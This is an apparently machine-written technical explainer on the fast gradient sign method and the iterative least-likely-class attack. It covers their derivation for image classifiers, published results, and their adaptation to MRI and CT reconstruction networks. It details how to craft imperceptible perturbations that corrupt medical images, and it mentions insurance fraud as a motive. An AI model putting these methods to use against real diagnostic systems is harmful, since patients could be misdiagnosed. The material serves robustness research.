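# The fast gradient sign method and the iterative least-likely-class attack on medical image reconstruction networks

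## Scans, reconstruction networks and small changes to their input

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the iterative least-likely-class attack make a neural network fail by changing its input too slightly for a person to notice. Both come from research on image classifiers, networks that classify what a picture shows. Researchers in medical imaging have since adapted attacks of this type to networks that compute an image from a scanner's raw signals, mostly in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and sometimes in computed tomography (CT). How much harm a small change can do to the reconstructed image depends on what the scanner records and how the network turns that record into an image.

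### From measurements to an image

An MRI scanner applies a sequence of magnetic fields, and the body emits a weak electromagnetic signal in response, which a receiver coil next to the patient picks up. Each measurement gives the strength and phase of one spatial frequency, a pattern of coarse or fine stripes that contributes to the image. These measurements form a grid called k-space. The low frequencies at its centre carry overall brightness and large shapes, and the high frequencies towards its edges carry fine detail. Once the scanner has filled the whole grid, an inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image.

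In CT, an X-ray source circles the patient while detectors record how much of the beam gets through along many straight lines. The projections from all angles form a sinogram, which is the raw data for CT. The Radon transform maps an image to its sinogram. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, treat MRI and CT reconstruction as instances of the same mathematical problem, so results on MRI have some bearing on CT.

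Both kinds of scan have reasons to measure less than a full image needs. In CT, taking fewer projections lowers the X-ray dose. In MRI, the scanner fills k-space line by line, so skipping lines shortens the scan. An MRI examination can easily last more than half an hour, according to *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a large public collection of raw knee and brain scans. Long examinations are uncomfortable, patients move and blur the image, and fewer patients can be scanned in a day. The acceleration factor R is the number of measurements in a full scan divided by the number actually taken. The fastMRI benchmark sets R to 4 or 8 and always keeps a block of lines at the centre of k-space, 8% of all lines at R = 4 and 4% at R = 8.

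One equation describes the whole process:

y = Ex + n

Here x is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements and n is noise. E is the forward operator, the mathematical model that turns an image into the scanner's measurements. In MRI, it multiplies the image by each receiver coil's sensitivity, takes the Fourier transform and drops the frequencies that the scanner did not measure. The notation follows *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021); other papers write A or Φ for E.

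Reconstruction means working back from y to x, and the equation has more than one solution. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unknown values, but a scan with one coil at R = 4 supplies only about 25,600 measurements. The operator E turns any pattern that consists only of skipped frequencies into zeros, so adding such a pattern to the true image does not change y. Infinitely many images therefore fit the same data. Most of them look like nothing in a human body, but the data cannot rule them out, so the reconstruction method has to assume something about what real images look like.

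Modern scanners reduce the problem by using several coils at once. With 15 coils, as in the fastMRI knee scans, even a scan at R = 4 yields nearly four times as many numbers as there are pixels. But the coils' fields of view overlap, so their measurements partly repeat one another, and solving the equation amplifies noise. The problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that a small change in y can produce a large change in the image that fits y best. This is a property of the scan and its operator E, whatever software does the reconstruction, so when a small disturbance greatly changes a method's output, its neural network is not necessarily the cause.

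### Methods of reconstruction

The crudest method fills every k-space position that the scanner skipped with a zero and then applies the inverse Fourier transform, which produces the zero-filled image. Regularly spaced gaps cause aliasing, an error in which shifted copies of the anatomy overlap, while randomly spaced gaps make the error look more like noise. In the notation above, the zero-filled image is Eᴴy, where Eᴴ, the conjugate transpose of E, maps measurements back to image space. Many networks take this image as their input, though few radiologists would want to read it.

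Classical methods do better without any training. Parallel imaging exploits the differences between coils. Its SENSE variant looks for the image that, seen through every coil's known sensitivity, best reproduces the measurements, while GRAPPA fills each gap in k-space with a weighted combination of recorded neighbours. Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical acceleration with parallel imaging at two to three. Compressed sensing, which dates from 2006, adds an explicit assumption about images and minimises

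½‖Ex − y‖² + λP(x)

The first term measures disagreement with the data. The second is a penalty P on implausible images, weighted by a factor λ that the designer chooses. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise and aliasing but also tends to remove fine texture that belongs in the image.

Neural networks replace the hand-made penalty with patterns learned from thousands of earlier scans. The simplest kind treats reconstruction as cleaning up an image. In Zbontar and colleagues' baseline for single-coil data, a U-Net turns the zero-filled image into a corrected one. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages to capture its large structures, then enlarges it again, passing fine detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size. Zbontar and colleagues trained theirs on 973 knee volumes to match reference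 images from full scans. The network receives the measurements only through the zero-filled image and does not check its output against them.

An unrolled network does make that check. It takes an iterative algorithm of the compressed-sensing type, fixes the number of rounds, and puts a small network where the penalty used to be. One round of the variational network, an influential early design, reads

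xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜEᴴ(Exₜ − y) + CNN(xₜ)

The bracket is the difference between what the scanner would have measured from the current image and what it did measure. Eᴴ maps this difference back into the image, and the step size ηₜ sets how much of it to remove. This is the data-consistency step. CNN, a convolutional network, supplies the learned correction. Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, apply the same scheme in k-space. Their model, the E2E-VarNet, has 12 rounds with a U-Net in each and about 30 million parameters in total, and a small additional network estimates the coil sensitivities from the centre of k-space. It is a frequent target in attack studies. Its data-consistency step acts only at the k-space positions that the scanner recorded, and the learned part fills in the rest. The step also compares the image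 with y, including any errors in y, so a disturbance of the measurements enters again in every round.

Besides these two designs, *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes AUTOMAP, which learns the whole path from k-space to image without an explicit E; methods that plug a ready-made denoiser into a classical algorithm; generative models such as diffusion models; and networks that fit a single scan with no training set.

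### Outputs, losses and scores

An attack has to suit the network's output. A classifier gives one label for a whole image, such as "meniscal tear" or "no tear", usually by computing a probability for each possible label. A segmentation network classifies each of the image's 102,400 pixels, for example as bone, cartilage or background. A reconstruction network predicts a number for each pixel, its brightness, and this kind of prediction is called regression. There are no classes from which an attacker could pick the least likely, and there is no definite point at which the output changes from right to wrong. Buğday and colleagues note that the success of an attack on a classifier is easy to measure by the misclassification rate, whereas an attack on a network that produces images requires some measure of similarity between the output and a reference.

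During training, the loss plays this role. It is a single number that grows as the output moves away from the desired one. The U-Net above uses the mean absolute difference per pixel, many other networks use the mean squared error (MSE), and the E2E-VarNet uses a similarity score with its sign reversed. For reporting quality, most studies rely on two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the squared error with the brightest value in the reference:

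PSNR = 10 log₁₀(max² / MSE)

Its unit is the decibel, and higher is better. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the peak brightness, at 40 dB a hundredth. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window, 7 by 7 pixels in fastMRI, over the two images and compares their average brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σ₁₂ at each place:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

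The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable where the image is nearly black. Identical images score 1.

Both scores average over the whole image, but signs of disease often occupy only a small part of it. Suppose a reconstruction is perfect except for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, where it is wrong by half the peak brightness. The PSNR is still about 42 dB, which would usually be considered excellent, even if those 25 pixels held the only sign of a tear. Heckel and colleagues make the same point about knees, where most abnormalities sit in small regions of cartilage, meniscus and ligament, while bone and muscle fill most of the picture. A modest fall in PSNR or SSIM under attack can therefore accompany either a harmless loss of sharpness or a wrong diagnosis, and the only way to tell which is to look at the images.

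### Small changes on purpose

Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. Together, these derivatives form the gradient with respect to the input. If the derivative for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. FGSM and its iterative variants use this gradient to choose a change to the input.

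An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network's output becomes badly wrong. The alteration is called the perturbation, usually written δ, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attack may use, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm of δ is the biggest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 at every one of the 102,400 pixels has an L∞ norm of 0.001 and an L2 norm of 0.32. A change of 0.32 at one pixel has the same L2 norm but an L∞ norm 320 times as large, and it would show up as a bright or dark dot. FGSM uses the L∞ norm, which permits a tiny change to every pixel at once.

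A budget also means little unless we know where the attacker adds the perturbation. It can be added to the true image before the simulated scan, to k-space, or to the zero-filled image. Zhang and colleagues choose the zero-filled image. They argue that nobody has the fully sampled image of a patient whose scan was accelerated, and that a uniform limit per value is poorly suited to k-space because the signal is much stronger at the centre than at the edges. Other groups choose differently, so their values of ε are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

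Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can run calculations through it. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access to research networks is easy to get. The fastMRI code and trained versions of the U-Net and the E2E-VarNet are public.

### Why researchers attack reconstruction networks

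Clinical MRI systems are typically closed to outsiders, so sabotage is not the main worry. Heckel and colleagues regard attacks chiefly as a way to analyse how robust a reconstruction method is. Training and ordinary testing both use average error over many scans, but a method with a low average error can still fail disastrously on an input almost identical to a harmless one. An attack searches for such an input. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023) defines adversarial perturbations in MRI as worst-case additive perturbations, and *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) uses the search for them as a stability test, with early stopping to obtain a series of perturbations of growing size. Attacks are also used outside MRI and CT. *Beltrami-net* studies electrical impedance tomography, which maps the body's conductivity, and its attack maximises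 the squared L2 change in the output minus a penalty on the squared L2 size of the change in the input.

For some classical methods, it has been proven that a small change in the input can change the output only by a limited amount. Deep reconstruction networks mostly lack such proofs, and *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) presents attacks as an empirical substitute. However, an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst error possible within the perturbation budget. If it finds no large error, a stronger attack still might.

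The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of clinical studies, distinguishes instability, where a small disturbance causes severe artefacts or a loss of image quality, from hallucination, where the reconstruction adds or removes a realistic-looking detail. A radiologist who sees a grossly distorted image can order another scan, but has no such warning when the reconstruction adds a plausible detail or removes a lesion cleanly.

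## How the two attacks work on image classifiers

For a classifier, the loss whose gradient guides both attacks is easy to write down. If p(y|X) is the probability that the network gives to class y for an image X, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

J(X, y) = −log p(y|X)

Here y stands for a class, as in most papers on classifiers, not for a scanner's measurements. The loss for y is 0 if the network gives class y a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

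### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Early searches for adversarial examples ran a slow numerical optimisation for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula. Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i, and n for the number of pixels. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

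J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens at the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. The most that gᵢδᵢ can contribute is ε|gᵢ|. To get it, the attacker raises the pixel by ε if its derivative is positive and lowers it by ε if the derivative is negative. Doing this at every pixel gives

δ = ε·sign(g)

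which raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). No other perturbation within the budget raises it more. The size of a derivative plays no part in the choice, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 3. Under an L2 budget the best perturbation would instead be proportional to g itself, with most of the change at the most sensitive pixels. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

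The rise in the linearised loss is a sum over pixels, so it can be large even when ε is tiny. If the derivatives at the n pixels have an average size m, the rise is εmn, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are. With ε = 0.001 and m = 0.01, the linearised loss rises by less than 0.01 on an image of 28 by 28 pixels. On an image of 320 by 320 pixels it rises by 1.02, which would cut the probability of the correct class from 90% to 32%. Random noise of the same strength changes the loss far less, because its effects at different pixels mostly cancel. If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random and the derivatives are of similar size, the typical effect is about εm√n, or 0.003 for the larger image. The rise from FGSM is √n times as large, which is 320 times for that image.

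The best-known demonstration used a picture of a panda and GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. A person sees no difference between the original and altered pictures. The network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure.

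### The linearity argument

The formula treats the loss as linear. Deep networks are not linear functions, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the formula to work, because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. One such part is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On this view, adversarial examples come from too much linearity combined with a large number of inputs. Earlier researchers had attributed them to extreme non-linearity or overfitting.

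Some of the evidence comes from logistic regression, a model simple enough for FGSM to find the exact worst case. A model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images with ε = 0.25. That ε is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them. With the same ε and all ten digits, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

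The argument may also explain why different models fail on the same adversarial example. If they all approximate the same linear classifier, a perturbation that fools one will fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear until it converts scores into probabilities. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. An ensemble that averaged the outputs of twelve networks still erred on 91.1% of the examples made to attack it.

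Later measurements count against a strict version of the linearity argument. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each. If linearity were the whole explanation, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different ones, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. This weakens the explanation more than the attack, because FGSM only needs the signs of the gradient at the clean image to remain a fair guide out to a distance of ε, which is more likely when ε is small.

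### Repeated steps and a chosen wrong class

When the gradient changes a lot within the budget, an attacker can take smaller steps and recompute it after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. They measure pixel values and ε on a scale from 0 to 255, and the method runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, X₀ = X.
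2. Compute the gradient of J(Xₙ, y_true), the loss for the correct class, with respect to the current image Xₙ.
3. Raise each pixel by α where the derivative is positive and lower it by α where it is negative.
4. Clip the result, so that no pixel differs from its clean value by more than ε or leaves the range from 0 to 255.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

Both this method and FGSM push the network away from the right answer without choosing a wrong one. Kurakin and colleagues considered that good enough for data with a few very distinct classes, such as the ten digits. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them close relatives, and an untargeted attack may achieve no more than swapping one breed of sled dog for another. They wanted a more serious error, such as a dog classified as an airplane. A good classifier usually gives its lowest probability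 to something very unlike the object in the picture, so they took that class as the target. The iterative least-likely-class attack differs from the basic method in the choice of class and in the sign of the step:

1. Run the clean image through the network and choose y_LL = argmin p(y|X), the class with the lowest probability. Keep this target throughout.
2. Start from the clean image, X₀ = X.
3. Compute the gradient of J(Xₙ, y_LL), the loss for the target class.
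4. Step down this loss by setting each pixel to Xₙ − α·sign(gradient), which makes the target class more probable.
5. Clip as before.
6. Go back to step 3 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel, and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, which is 5 iterations for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This heuristic gives a pixel a few more steps than it needs to reach the edge of its allowed range, and keeps the computation manageable for experiments on 50,000 images.

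A small example shows how the two directions can differ. Suppose a classifier scores pictures for three classes, husky, malamute and airplane. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A picture of a husky, made of two pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, gets scores of 3, 2 and 0. Raising pixel 1 by one unit adds 8 to the malamute score and subtracts 6 from the airplane score. Raising pixel 2 by one unit adds 4 to the malamute score and 10 to the airplane score. Neither pixel affects the husky score.

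The derivative of the husky loss with respect to a pixel is the sum of these effects, each weighted by the current probability of its class. For pixel 1 it is 0.259 × 8 − 0.035 × 6, or about 1.87, and for pixel 2 about 1.39. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels. For the airplane loss the derivatives are about 7.87 and −8.61. The least-likely-class attack moves against these signs, so it lowers pixel 1 and raises pixel 2. With ε = 0.2 the results are:

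| Input | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Husky | Malamute | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | +0.2 | +0.2 | 19.4% | 78.5% | 2.1% |
| Least-likely-class attack | −0.2 | +0.2 | 41.9% | 6.9% | 51.2% |

FGSM ends at the malamute because weighting by probability favours the wrong class that is already most probable. The airplane starts with so little probability that it barely affects the untargeted gradient. The least-likely-class attack reaches the airplane with the same budget, producing a less confident but worse mistake. Two steps of 0.1 would give the same result as one of 0.2 because the scores in this toy classifier are linear and the gradient signs do not change between steps. In a deep network, the signs often change. A change of 0.2 would also be obvious in a real photograph, and is necessary here only because the example has just two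 pixels.

Iterative attacks of this type are now usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). Projection moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it, which for an L∞ budget is the clipping step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also start the attack from a random point within the budget, so repeated runs can follow different paths. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but the final losses were very similar. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find a much higher loss than PGD. Their experiments do not rule out isolated, much more harmful perturbations that gradient steps would seldom reach.

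### Success rates on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured the attacks on Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier of the time. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is the right one. FGSM raised the top-1 error to between 63% and 69% for ε from 2 to 32, compared with an error of about 22% on clean images. The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled the network in more than 99% of cases at ε = 16. Smaller budgets left more of the correct answers intact, as these top-1 accuracies for the normally trained network show:

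| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely class, one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Least-likely class, iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Combining iteration with the least likely class, y_LL, as the target worked much better than using either alone. A one-step attack on y_LL did no better at ε = 16 than at ε = 4, and the basic iterative method improved little with a larger ε. But every wrong answer counts as a success in the table, so the table does not show how often the network chose y_LL.

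The ranking reverses when the attacker has no access to the network under attack. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network, kept those that fooled it and passed them to another. At ε = 16, between 47% and 59% of the FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method and 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. They tentatively suggest that many small steps fit the perturbation too closely to one network's weights.

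The same experiments exposed a flaw in using FGSM as a test. Kurakin and colleagues tried adversarial training, which mixes newly generated adversarial examples into the training data. A network trained on FGSM examples scored 76.6% on clean images and 87.0% on FGSM images with ε = 16. The higher score on attacked images is caused by label leaking. The FGSM formula uses the correct label, y_true, and its single step turns that label into a simple, regular pattern in the image. A network that sees many such patterns during training can learn to infer the label from them, which raises its score on FGSM images.

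Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested another network with the one-step least-likely-class attack, which does not use the correct label, and label leaking disappeared. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial ones at ε = 16. They advise against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness, and suggest replacing that label with the network's most probable class. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. But training on one-step examples gave almost no protection against iterative ones. A network trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack classified only 1.5% of images correctly under the iterative version at ε = 16.

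### Printed and photographed images

All these attacks assume that the attacker can set exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the perturbations still fool the network after the images are printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and cropped the images out automatically. Each run used 102 randomly chosen images. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are photographed.

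At ε = 16, photography destroyed 12.5% of the FGSM examples, 40.4% of those from the basic iterative method and 72.2% of those from the least-likely-class attack. With the least-likely-class attack, the network classified 1% of the original files correctly and 60% of the photographs. With FGSM, it classified about 36% of both correctly. Smaller perturbations were more fragile. At ε = 2, the destruction rates were 61.1% for FGSM, 71.7% for the basic iterative method and 82.1% for the least-likely-class attack. These percentages are imprecise because each is based on at most 102 images, but FGSM had the lowest destruction rate at every ε.

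Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of pixel values that printing and photography disturb. Tests with simulated image changes support this. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method, and less than 20% of those from the least-likely-class attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the examples from the iterative methods. In a separate demonstration, printed images fooled a phone app running a different network. OpenAI shows a printed picture of a washing machine that a classifier labeled a safe.

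### Medical classifiers

Early attacks on medical images used the same algorithms. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three two-class classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in pictures of skin. PGD succeeded against all three, both with full access to the network and through a surrogate, a stand-in network on which the attacker computes the perturbation before using it on the real target. With only two classes, the least likely class is the one the network didn't predict. On any image the network classifies correctly, the least-likely-class attack and the basic iterative method therefore move each pixel in the same direction, so targeting the least likely class gives no advantage.

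Finlayson and colleagues worry mainly about fraud, such as a clinic altering images so that an insurer's software confirms a costly diagnosis. Such an attacker would rarely have access to the insurer's neural network. *CoRPA* (2025), which attacks chest X-ray classifiers, likewise calls black-box attacks much more realistic for diagnostic models. Even so, most of the classifier studies from 2018 to 2022 listed in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) use white-box tests with FGSM or PGD.

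Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied the surrogate case in detail. They attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. They set ε to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, the strongest perturbation that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. As a control, they randomly shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps its strength but destroys its pattern.

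| Images | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Lymph node | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The control rules out ordinary image damage as the main cause. FGSM did at least as well as the 20-step PGD attack, which matches the ImageNet finding that single-step perturbations transfer better.

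How well a surrogate attack works depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Many medical classifiers start from weights trained on ImageNet, and Finlayson and colleagues warned that this shared starting point could help attackers. Bortsova and colleagues confirmed this for retinal images. When target and surrogate had the same architecture and both started from ImageNet weights, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, a complete reversal of the ranking. When both started from random weights, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Lymph-node images showed the opposite pattern, with an AUC under attack of 0.61 after ImageNet training and 0.41 without it. ImageNet training had not improved accuracy on those images. With the same architecture, attacks were also much weaker when the surrogate was trained on data from different patients, so a hospital with private training data has some protection.

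In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), detectors distinguished attacked medical images from clean ones with AUCs close to 100%, even for types of attack absent from their training. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) cites work by Ma and colleagues, who concluded that medical images are easier to attack than natural ones and that the attacks are easier to detect. But standard FGSM and PGD are designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the loss, and Bortsova and colleagues note that attackers with such knowledge easily defeat many defences.

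### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The success rates from 2014 to 2018 are out of date. Most describe undefended networks no longer in use, and early claims of robustness often failed under better attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) presented three attacks that succeeded against it every time. A common reason for such reversals is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this failure and also warns that results under PGD depend heavily on its settings.

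FGSM alone is therefore no longer an adequate test. Mądry and colleagues had already compared it with PGD on a network trained with PGD examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the same ε for every attack, the network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

The usual tool is now AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. It is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks as two self-adjusting versions of PGD, one untargeted and one targeted, the targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. *Reducing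 information dependency* also cites a 2019 checklist under which researchers should use diverse attacks, adapt them to the defence and verify that they have converged.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, the earlier figures had in most cases overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. FGSM is still used to make training examples because it takes little compute, but AutoAttack shows that the resulting robustness can be fragile. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with one such method, R-FGSM, kept 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 0% at ε = 12/255. With N-FGSM, another variant, it kept 44.4% and 30.3%.

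AutoAttack is also inconclusive, since *Auto-ART* mentions a newer attack that was more effective against 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack's results also apply only to classifiers, because all four of its attacks use class scores. Testing a reconstruction network with it would require new loss functions.

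## Deriving the attacks for networks that output an image

FGSM and the least-likely-class attack both need a class label, which a reconstruction network neither receives nor produces. Published studies of attacks on such networks usually state the loss they chose without deriving it. Formulas and numerical examples below that have no named source are derived from the definitions, not taken from published work.

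### Squared error instead of cross-entropy

FGSM needs only a loss that the attacker can differentiate with respect to the input. Write z for the input of a reconstruction network f, which may be k-space data or a zero-filled image, and x for the reference image. The squared error

L(δ) = ‖f(z + δ) − x‖²

can then take the place of cross-entropy. Let J be the network's Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row k and column i is the derivative of output pixel k with respect to input value i. By the chain rule, the gradient at the clean input is

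g = 2Jᵀ(f(z) − x)

and FGSM again sets δ = ε·sign(g). The bracket is the error that the network makes without any attack, and Jᵀ translates it into the input changes that would enlarge it. An output pixel that already matches the reference contributes nothing to g. Classifiers follow the same pattern. There the gradient of cross-entropy is Jᵀ(p − q), where J refers to the class scores, p lists the predicted probabilities, and q has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

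Zhang, Jia and colleagues use this loss, averaged over the pixels, in *Instabilities in Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction with Small Adversarial Perturbations*, and set ε to 1/255 of the largest value in the zero-filled image. They also attack a classical SENSE reconstruction, which is possible because its solver is a chain of differentiable steps. Since FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, the MSE, its square root and the PSNR with a fixed peak all give the same perturbation. SSIM and the mean absolute error generally give different ones, because they weight the pixels' errors differently.

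The linearity argument for classifiers needs a correction here. Even if the reconstruction is exactly linear, its squared error is quadratic. With e = f(z) − x for the clean error,

L(δ) = ‖e‖² + 2eᵀJδ + ‖Jδ‖²

FGSM maximises the middle term and ignores the last one. A better clean reconstruction makes e smaller, so more of the possible damage comes from the last term.

### Attacks without a reference image

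An attacker with a real accelerated scan has no reference image, because nobody recorded the full data. Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, therefore measure the damage against the network's own clean output. With squared error, the loss becomes

L(δ) = ‖f(z + δ) − f(z)‖²

They call this an unsupervised attack and consider it the relevant case for MRI. Zhang and colleagues' FGSM formula contains x, so as written their attack works only in a laboratory, on scans with full data.

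If the loss compares the perturbed output with the clean output, plain FGSM leaves the input unchanged, because at δ = 0 the gradient is 2Jᵀ(f(z) − f(z)) = 0 and the sign of zero is zero. The basic iterative method also starts at δ = 0, so it never changes the input either. Other smooth measures of difference have the same problem, since their derivatives are also zero where the two images are identical. So does the loss with a reference image, in the special case where the clean reconstruction is perfect.

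*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains classifiers to give stable predictions, deals with the same difficulty. It compares the predicted probabilities before and after a perturbation, so its first derivative is zero as well, and the method turns to the second-order term. For squared error, that term is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

Under an L2 budget, the worst δ is the dominant eigenvector of JᵀJ, the pattern that the network amplifies most. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ and rescaling the result, which makes the vector increasingly similar to that pattern. *Virtual Adversarial Training* got good results on several benchmarks with a single multiplication.

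A random start fixes FGSM for the same reason. At a small random perturbation δ₀, the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJδ₀, which is one round of power iteration, and FGSM takes the sign of each entry of this gradient. An iterative attack takes further steps from there. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) also starts its search for harmful perturbations at a random point and uses gradient ascent.

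### A target image instead of the least likely class

The idea of a least likely output does have a counterpart in regression. Suppose the output f(z) is the mean of a Gaussian distribution with the same variance s² at every pixel. The negative log-probability of an image v is then

−log p(v|z) = ‖v − f(z)‖² / (2s²) + constant

An image becomes less likely the further it is from f(z). If brightness has no upper limit, there is no least likely image, because another image is always further away. If every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the least likely value for each pixel is the end of the range further from the output, so it is 1 where f(z) is below 0.5 and 0 where it is above. The least likely image is therefore a black-and-white negative of the reconstruction, with a white background and black where the tissue was bright.

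A negative of the image makes a poor target. Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely class to get a serious mistake, but a class such as "airplane" is the correct answer for some other photograph, while a negative of a knee is not correct for any scan. A small budget would also rarely bring the output close to the negative. The attack would mostly push dark areas brighter and bright areas darker.

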